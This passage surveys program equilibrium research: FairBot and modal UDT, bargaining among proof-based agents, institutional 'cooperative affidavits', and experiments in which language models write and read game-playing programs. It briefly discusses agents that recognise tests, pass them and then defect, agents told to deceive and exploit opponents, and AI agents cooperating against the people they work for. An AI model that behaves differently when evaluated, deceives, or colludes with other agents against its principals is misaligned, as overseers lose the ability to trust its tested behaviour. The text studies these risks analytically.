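The agent's theory has to suit the problem. The LessWrong user drnickbone had shown that every decision theory T fails on some fair problem. In that problem, the world computes which action T would choose. Any agent that takes that action gets the second-best outcome and any agent that takes a different one gets the best, so an agent that always takes some other action does better than T. The problem is fair because T gets no special treatment.

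The two theorems are consistent because modal UDT with any fixed theory fails on some problem of this kind, but a version with a stronger theory solves that problem and fails on another. One commenter objected that the winning agent is no wiser than T. The commenter argued that the agent has to compute for longer than T does to find the right action by reasoning, so its success reflects greater computing power.

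Modal UDT has a more serious problem outside the theorem's scope, in worlds that use proofs to predict the agent, as FairBot does. In the match below, modal UDT considers defection before cooperation.

| Level | First search to succeed | Modal UDT | FairBot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Defecting yields 3 | D | C |
| 1 | Defecting yields 3 | D | D |
| 2 | Cooperating yields 3 | C | D |
| 3 and higher | Cooperating yields −1 | C | D |

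Modal UDT gets the sucker's payoff, −1. Because it defects at level 0, PA cannot prove that it cooperates, so FairBot defects. PA can prove that modal UDT gets −1 if it cooperates, but not that it gets 0 if it defects, because that requires proving that FairBot's search fails. Cooperation is the only action with a provable outcome, so modal UDT cooperates. If it searches for proofs in PA+1, it defects and gets 0. No stronger theory lets it earn the 2 points that CooperateBot gets, because it still defects at level 0.

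A modified agent, *escalating modal UDT*, uses a stronger theory for each search, so that later searches can assume that the earlier theories are consistent. *PA+100 cannot always predict modal UDT* shows that this does not solve the problem, because an agent that always takes the same action can do better than escalating modal UDT when the world uses a theory of this kind to predict the agent.

Modal UDT answers the objection that FairBot doesn't maximize anything, but it loses to the program whose cooperation prompted the work. One participant in the discussion of the halting-oracle model had already noted that there was a reasonable account of fair problems but no good account of even slightly unfair ones.

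### Several good outcomes

In the prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation is the obvious outcome for two players to aim for, but other games have several good outcomes that the players rank differently. Suppose two programs divide ten coins. Each proposes a division, and they receive the coins only if the proposals match. Ann's program proposes 7 coins for Ann and 3 for Bob if it finds a proof that Bob's program proposes the same. Otherwise, it looks for a proof that Bob's program proposes an equal division, and proposes that if it finds one. If it finds neither proof, it proposes nothing. Bob's program follows the same rule, except that it first tries to get 7 coins for Bob.

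At level 0 each program makes the proposal it ranks highest. Neither proposal is one the other program was searching for, so every search from level 1 on fails. Both programs get nothing, although each would have accepted 5 coins.

Running the second search in PA+1 solves this case, because that search ignores level 0. Both programs then propose the equal division from level 1 on. But their programmers had to include the same fallback, and provability logic doesn't determine which one they choose. If Ann's and Bob's programs each refused to accept fewer than 6 coins, no stronger theory could produce an agreement.

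Classical game theory also does not determine which of several equilibria players will reach, so the difficulty is not unique to modal agents. It matters more for superrationality, which was supposed to lead players to an answer by reasoning alone. Ann and Bob can reason in the same way and still each want the larger share.

Additional players make agreement harder. Barasz and colleagues mention three agents who must divide a prize and lose it unless a majority agrees. Mennen's *Modal combat for games other than the prisoner's dilemma* has a similar example in which three pirates divide ten gold coins. If two propose the same division, it takes effect; otherwise the coins go overboard. Whatever the pirates plan, some pair can do better by taking the third pirate's share. Replacing the pirates with modal agents does not change this, even if the agents can randomize.

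Mennen had hoped to learn whether modal agents were a good general model of coordination. It would have been a good sign if every game had an equilibrium that no other outcome could improve on for all the players. If some games had none, modal combat might be a "one-act pony" that works only in the prisoner's dilemma. Mennen thought such equilibria probably always exist for agents that can randomize, but sometimes require agents of unlimited rank. Mennen was unsure how to interpret that.

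### The turn to logical induction

Researchers gave two reasons for turning from proofs to the probabilities of logical inductors. A commenter on Mennen's post said that, in their opinion, modal combat was "increasingly deprecated", and pointed to difficulties like the ones Mennen had found. A comment on Arbital's entry gives the more general reason that provability logic is more restrictive than logical inductors.

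The match between modal UDT and FairBot illustrates the restriction. Modal UDT cannot prove what would happen if it defected, so it ignores defection and accepts a guaranteed loss. An agent that used probabilities could judge that FairBot would very likely defect whatever the agent did, and so defect too. It could also compare actions whose outcomes it can neither prove nor refute, as any reasoner with limited time normally must.

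Agents that reason with probabilities still face the other difficulties, and they lose the cooperation that Löb's theorem guaranteed. Barasz and colleagues had also warned that probabilistic reasoning lets agents randomize their moves, which introduces all the complications of bargaining and some new ones.

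## What the results were taken to show about real AI agents

Levine takes the FairBot theorem as a proof of concept that AI systems can cooperate in a way people cannot. An AI system consists of code and data, which another system could in principle read in full. People judge each other's intentions from tone of voice, body language and facial expressions, and they use contracts, treaties and audits when they need firmer assurance. Levine expects games between programs to be a natural model for how AI agents deal with one another.

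LaVictoire, a workshop participant, called the result "a far cry from a practical approach" when he announced it. When a reader asked what practical use it might have, another replied that there was probably little. Most cooperation depends on kinship, repeated dealings or reputation, and people will rarely meet a stranger whose source code they can reliably read.

Barasz and colleagues explained their answer of "no, not yet" by writing that governments and corporations might resemble their agents more closely than individual people do, but that applying the theorems to organizations would not be straightforward either. LaVictoire and colleagues added that even artificial agents would seldom have access to each other's code. They studied full access as the extreme case, since agents that deal with each other usually know at least a little about each other.

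### Companies that read each other's rules

*Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* is more hopeful about organizations, because one company can read another's bylaws much as a program reads source code. Economists had already used similar models for legal contracts and price competition.

Critch, Dennis and Russell imagine two institutions that have both adopted FairBot's rule as a policy, so each will cooperate once it knows that the other will. Representatives of each institution inspect the other's policies, culture and staff. They attach their findings to a joint statement called a "cooperative affidavit", which contains the following argument:

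1. This statement and the attached records are a prediction that both institutions will cooperate.
2. Members of both institutions can read them and can therefore tell that the other institution will cooperate.
3. Each institution's policy is to cooperate once it concludes that the other will.
4. Both institutions will therefore cooperate.

The affidavit only triggers policies that both institutions already have. It adds no penalty for defecting, so it is not a contract. The argument is circular, but Löb's theorem shows that some circular arguments of this kind are valid. To make the parallel closer, Critch, Dennis and Russell would like a proof of Löb's theorem that refers to itself as a whole, as the affidavit does, but nobody has found one.

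The parallel is weakest at step 2. A FairBot can check a proof mechanically, but employees who read the affidavit have to decide whether to believe it. If they doubt it, their institution can defect without breaking its own policy. Policies and culture can also change after the inspection, whereas the source code in the theorems stays fixed.

Critch, Dennis and Russell also see the theorems as a model of self-fulfilling prophecies. Social scientists have studied how teachers' expectations affect their students and how a currency can collapse because investors expect it to. The theorems describe prophecies that come true in a single encounter. Applying the theorems to real events is harder. They quote the economist Paul Krugman's warning that it is very difficult to tell a self-fulfilling crisis from one that reasonable doubts about the future had made inevitable.

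The paper's last argument for institutions concerns ordinary Nash equilibria. In many one-shot games, a player has reason to make its equilibrium move only if it expects the others to make theirs. Players who understand each other that well could often use the same understanding to reveal commitments like FairBot's and reach a better outcome. This argument works less well for the prisoner's dilemma, because defection is the better move whatever the other player does, so two players can both defect without knowing anything about each other.

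### Disclosing the program that will run

The theorems assume that each program reads the code that its opponent will actually run. If a DefectBot could present FairBot's code as its own, a FairBot would prove that the code it was shown cooperates, cooperate in turn, and get the sucker's payoff. FairBot is unexploitable only if such substitutions are impossible.

In a tournament, the published program is the one that runs, because the organizer runs the programs that the players submitted. There is no such assurance when an AI agent runs on its owner's servers, since the owner could publish one program and run another. A third party that both owners trust could run both programs, but then the owners need a way to establish that trust.

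A theorem by Duclaux and colleagues shows how much depends on this condition. Suppose each player can always replace its program with another that looks the same to the opponent but makes whichever move the player wants. If the players do not randomize, the equilibria have the same outcomes as those of the original game, so in the prisoner's dilemma both players defect. The proof is that if two programs cooperated, one player could switch to a lookalike that defects. The opponent would still cooperate, and the player's payoff would rise from 2 to 3.

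The theorem applies to test results as well as to source code. If an opponent knows only how an AI agent behaved on a set of tests, an agent that can distinguish the tests from the real match can pass them all and then defect in the match. Duclaux and colleagues connect this to *evaluation awareness*, the ability of some AI models to recognize when someone is testing them.

### Proving what a trained network will do

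The proof that two FairBots cooperate relies on their rule being written explicitly in their code. A language model's behaviour depends on a very large number of numerical weights set by training, and nobody can point to a line of code that contains its rule.

Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, explain why one network would gain little from receiving another's weights. The receiving network would need to accept millions or billions of numbers as input, and if two networks read each other, each would have to grow to take in the other. The weights are also an arbitrary description of behaviour, because reordering a network's internal units changes the list of weights but not what the network does.

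Levine notes that engineers can often follow a model's thinking only by reading the text it produces while reasoning. The researchers who investigated the July 2026 hack of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, relied on such transcripts. They are useful evidence of what a model has done, but they do not prove what it will do next.

Peano Arithmetic can in principle prove what a network will output for a given input, by working through the whole calculation. But two networks that tried to predict each other this way would face the same endless regress as two agents that simulate each other. A proof about FairBot's code can be much shorter than a run of that code, but nobody has found a way to get comparably short proofs about large trained networks.

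One argument is that agents may not need formal proofs. Critch, Dennis and Russell list the abilities that the bounded Löb theorem uses. An agent needs a language that can express numbers and computable functions, a way to derive beliefs from other beliefs, and a way to refer to those derivations and the effort they take. Gaining any of these abilities would make a reasoner that lacked it more powerful, so they expect very general AI systems to have them all. But FairBot's safety also depends on its never proving anything false, and a language model could have all these abilities and still make mistakes in its derivations.

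Another reply is to use probabilities. LaVictoire and colleagues suggested that realistic agents would have probabilistic beliefs about each other's algorithms, and that their results might extend to such agents insofar as deduction still matters to them. The randomizing program from the 2022 paper, however, still needs a proof of how likely its opponent is to cooperate. Levine points to logical inductors, which could estimate that likelihood before a proof is available, but without the guarantee that Löb's theorem gives.

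The most direct reply is to have AI agents write short, readable programs that play for them. An opponent then has to analyse only the program, not the network that wrote it. Programs like FairBotₖ would encourage this, because they cooperate only with opponents whose cooperation they can verify. An agent that submitted code too tangled to verify would lose the benefits of cooperation, even if its program would have cooperated.

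Even for short programs, searching for proofs may take too much computation. Nobody knows what proof budget two FairBots need, and the time to check every candidate proof grows exponentially with the budget. Critch, Dennis and Russell respond that the theorem does not depend on the order of the search. If both programs happened to try the right proof first, they would cooperate within a fraction of a second. A practical version would need to find the right proof quickly for opponents written in many different ways, and allowing more variety would slow the search. Critch, Dennis and Russell conjecture that two FairBots could cooperate on an ordinary computer, but nobody has built such a pair.

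### Language models that write and read programs

Language models do not seem to cooperate in one-shot dilemmas without such an arrangement. Tewolde's *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* describes an experiment in which six models made more than 50,000 decisions while playing several games against each other. They scored 0.072 on a scale where 0 means that everyone defects and 1 means full cooperation.

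The same models did much better when they could agree on payments that depended on their moves (0.801) or let a mediator choose for them (0.695). Playing repeatedly with the same partner gave 0.587, and two versions of a reputation system gave 0.321 and 0.227. Mediation is the closest of these to program equilibrium because the mediator's choice can depend on which other players also delegated their moves, though none of the arrangements required a model to read another's code.

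Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, tested whether models can do that. They took 239 programs for the iterated prisoner's dilemma from a public library and asked models whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with an opponent that always cooperates. To keep models from relying on names such as "Tit for Tat", they repeated the test with the class names hidden and then with all names scrambled. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for five of the twelve models.

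| Model | Original code | Class names hidden | All names scrambled |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 87.6 | 88.0 | 84.2 |
| Kimi K2 | 86.7 | 85.9 | 83.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 86.3 | 87.6 | 81.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 85.1 | 85.1 | 83.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 (7B) | 75.1 | 75.1 | 65.6 |

All of these models were instructed to reason step by step, except o4-mini, which already reasons before answering. These instructions raised Mistral Small's score on the original code from 40.2% to 79.7%. Programs that made random choices were harder to classify.

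These models are well behind the best ones of late 2026, so the scores are weak evidence of what current models can do. The task is also easier than the one FairBot faces. The programs played against an unconditional cooperator, so no model had to predict a program that was predicting its opponent. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner found the correct answers just by running each program for ten rounds.

In a second experiment, pairs of agents based on Kimi K2 wrote programs to play against each other. Each agent described a strategy in words and then implemented it in Python. The two programs received each other's source code and played ten rounds of a game. The agents then saw the result and their opponent's code, and wrote new programs. This happened ten times in each run, and each pairing had ten runs.

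The two games were the iterated prisoner's dilemma and the Coin Game, in which a red and a blue player move around a grid collecting coins. A player gains 1 point for a coin of its own colour and loses 2 when the opponent takes one of that colour.

Some agents were told only to maximize their own score. Others were told to do so without deception or exploitation, and a third group was allowed to deceive. Another language model, GPT-4o, classified the strategies. The cooperative agents mostly wrote defences against their opponents' earlier programs and sometimes copied those programs. The deceptive agents tried hardest to exploit their opponents and were the only ones to use feints regularly. One of them wrote a Coin Game program that considered each possible move, simulated the opponent's reply and chose the move with the best resulting score. Even so, the deceptive agents did not score much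 better than their opponents.

The programs used their opponents' code most in the first of the ten rounds of writing, and this use then fell sharply. The agents still responded to each other when they rewrote their programs. In the prisoner's dilemma, the programs became simpler over time and came to resemble tit-for-tat, while in the Coin Game they mostly became more complex.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also calculated which type of agent would spread if higher scores led to more copies. In the Coin Game, agents that simply maximized their score took over. In the prisoner's dilemma, a population of cooperative agents and a population of deceptive agents were both stable.

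The paper describes these outcomes as approximate program equilibria, but the evidence is limited. Each match lasted ten rounds, so programs could reward and punish each other's earlier moves, as in any repeated game. Cooperation did not require reading source code, and the agents largely stopped doing so. A one-shot game would have better tested whether visible code makes a difference. The population calculation also compared only three sets of instructions, so it does not rule out a better program.

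In related work, Lin and colleagues used o4-mini to write programs for two players in turn. The model read the opponent's program, wrote a reply, and revised it after seeing error messages and the results of trial games. In three games where both players always receive the same payoff, the programs quickly reached the best outcome. One of these games gives each player a payoff of 11 if both choose their first action, but −30 if one chooses the first and the other the second.

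In a harder task, two agents had to meet on a grid to collect food together. Performance varied widely and fell towards the end, so the method kept the best pair of programs, which came from the sixteenth revision. The players in all these games had the same interests, so they had no temptation to defect. The model that wrote the programs read their code, but the finished programs did not read each other's. The experiment therefore shows that a model can adapt a program to a known opponent, which is less than FairBot does.

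### Equilibria among eight programs

Duclaux and colleagues used programs whose match outcomes they had already worked out, so they did not need a model to interpret any code. Each player could submit one of eight programs or choose among them at random. The eight were CooperateBot, DefectBot, FairBotₖ, CUPOD, three entries from the 2013 tournament (DBot, OBot and EBot), and a tit-for-tat program that treats each opponent as that opponent treats CooperateBot. The results below assume that the budget is too small to fit a proof that a search fails.

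When the players have full access to each other's code, the game has 21 *extreme equilibria*, the corner points that can be mixed to produce all the other equilibria. These 21 form three groups.

| Equilibria | Chance of mutual cooperation | Payoff to each player |
|---|---|---|
| FairBotₖ, alone or mixed with CooperateBot and tit-for-tat | 1 | 2 |
| A mixture of CooperateBot, OBot and EBot | 11/18 | 1.5 |
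| Mutual defection | 0 | 0 |

Because of the payoffs, both players choose FairBotₖ with a probability of at least 1/9 in every fully cooperative equilibrium. Suppose a player chooses CooperateBot with probability *c*, tit-for-tat with probability *t*, and FairBotₖ otherwise.

- An opponent that switches to DefectBot gets 3 points from CooperateBot and nothing from the other two. The switch does not pay if 3*c* is at most 2.
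- An opponent that switches to OBot gets 2 points from CooperateBot, 3 from tit-for-tat and nothing from FairBotₖ. The switch does not pay if 2*c* + 3*t* is at most 2.

Together, these limits keep *c* + *t* at or below 8/9, so FairBotₖ's share is at least 1/9. A small share of FairBots can therefore protect a much larger share of exploitable programs.

The middle group contains a single equilibrium, in which each player chooses CooperateBot half the time, OBot a third of the time and EBot a sixth of the time. EBot exploits CooperateBot, OBot exploits EBot, and CooperateBot scores higher against OBot than OBot does against itself. At these proportions, all three earn 1.5 points on average.

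The simulated populations all ended in the fully cooperative group, but with different mixtures of programs, and the mixture affects which programs can invade next. DefectBot, DBot and EBot can all invade a population of CooperateBots, and OBot can invade a population of tit-for-tat programs. None of the eight programs gets a higher payoff against FairBotₖ than FairBotₖ gets against itself.

### When programs know their opponents only in part

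Duclaux and colleagues then took away the programs' full access to each other's code. Each program instead received a signal that gave a probability for each of the eight programs it might be facing. Two numbers describe the situation:

- *Transparency* is the share of the uncertainty about the opponent's identity that the signal removes. At 0, the signal reveals nothing about the opponent. At 1, it identifies the opponent exactly.
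- *Caution* is how sure a program must be before it cooperates. The program adds up the probabilities of all the opponents it would cooperate with if it knew their identity, and it cooperates if the total is at least equal to its caution.

For example, suppose a FairBotₖ receives a signal that its opponent is another FairBotₖ with probability 0.7 and DefectBot with probability 0.3. It cooperates if its caution is 0.6 and defects if its caution is 0.8. If it cooperates with DefectBot, it gets the sucker's payoff, so FairBotₖ can now be exploited.

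The study used behavioural signals, which tend to mix up programs that make the same moves against most opponents, and syntactic signals, which tend to mix up programs whose code looks similar. For both kinds, the researchers calculated the equilibria and simulated populations at 101 levels of transparency and nine levels of caution.

Full cooperation appeared suddenly as transparency rose. With behavioural signals and a caution of 0.8, every equilibrium was mutual defection at a transparency of 0.47. At 0.48, a fully cooperative equilibrium appeared and every simulated population reached it. With a caution of 0.5, the threshold was 0.14 for behavioural signals and 0.07 for syntactic ones. With a caution of 1, cooperation required full transparency with both kinds of signal.

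Below the transparency threshold, populations ended in mutual defection, except in three narrow ranges of low transparency where behavioural signals led to endless cycles. When proofs that a search fails did fit within the budget, high transparency still produced full cooperation, but there was no single threshold.

The shift is sudden partly because each program switches from defection to cooperation when a total passes a fixed number. A small change in the signal can therefore reverse several moves at once. A program with a caution of 1 defects if it gives any probability to an opponent it would defect against. The value of 0.48 depends on these eight programs and on how the researchers constructed the signals, so it is not an estimate for real AI agents.

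The fixed list of programs is a more serious limitation. A player who could write a new program might change only the final move in FairBotₖ's code, producing a defector that a syntactic signal would barely distinguish from the original. The theorem about undetectable changes describes the extreme case, in which such lookalikes are always available and cooperation disappears. Duclaux and colleagues also leave open whether more transparency favours cooperation in general. Better information makes defectors easier to detect, but it also changes what every program receives and so may change how it acts.

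The same cooperation could also serve AI agents against the people they work for, so more transparency between agents is not always desirable.

Duclaux and colleagues acknowledge the large gap between their programs and language models. They hope that methods for studying the inside of a neural network will identify features that let other agents predict its behaviour. An agent would also have to use such information sensibly, and the experiments that Tewolde describes suggest that current models often do not. When researchers told models how similar they were to their opponents, the models generally cooperated more if the reported similarity was higher. But it made little difference whether the score came from a meaningful comparison or an arbitrary random one, and the models tended to overestimate how similar they were to others.
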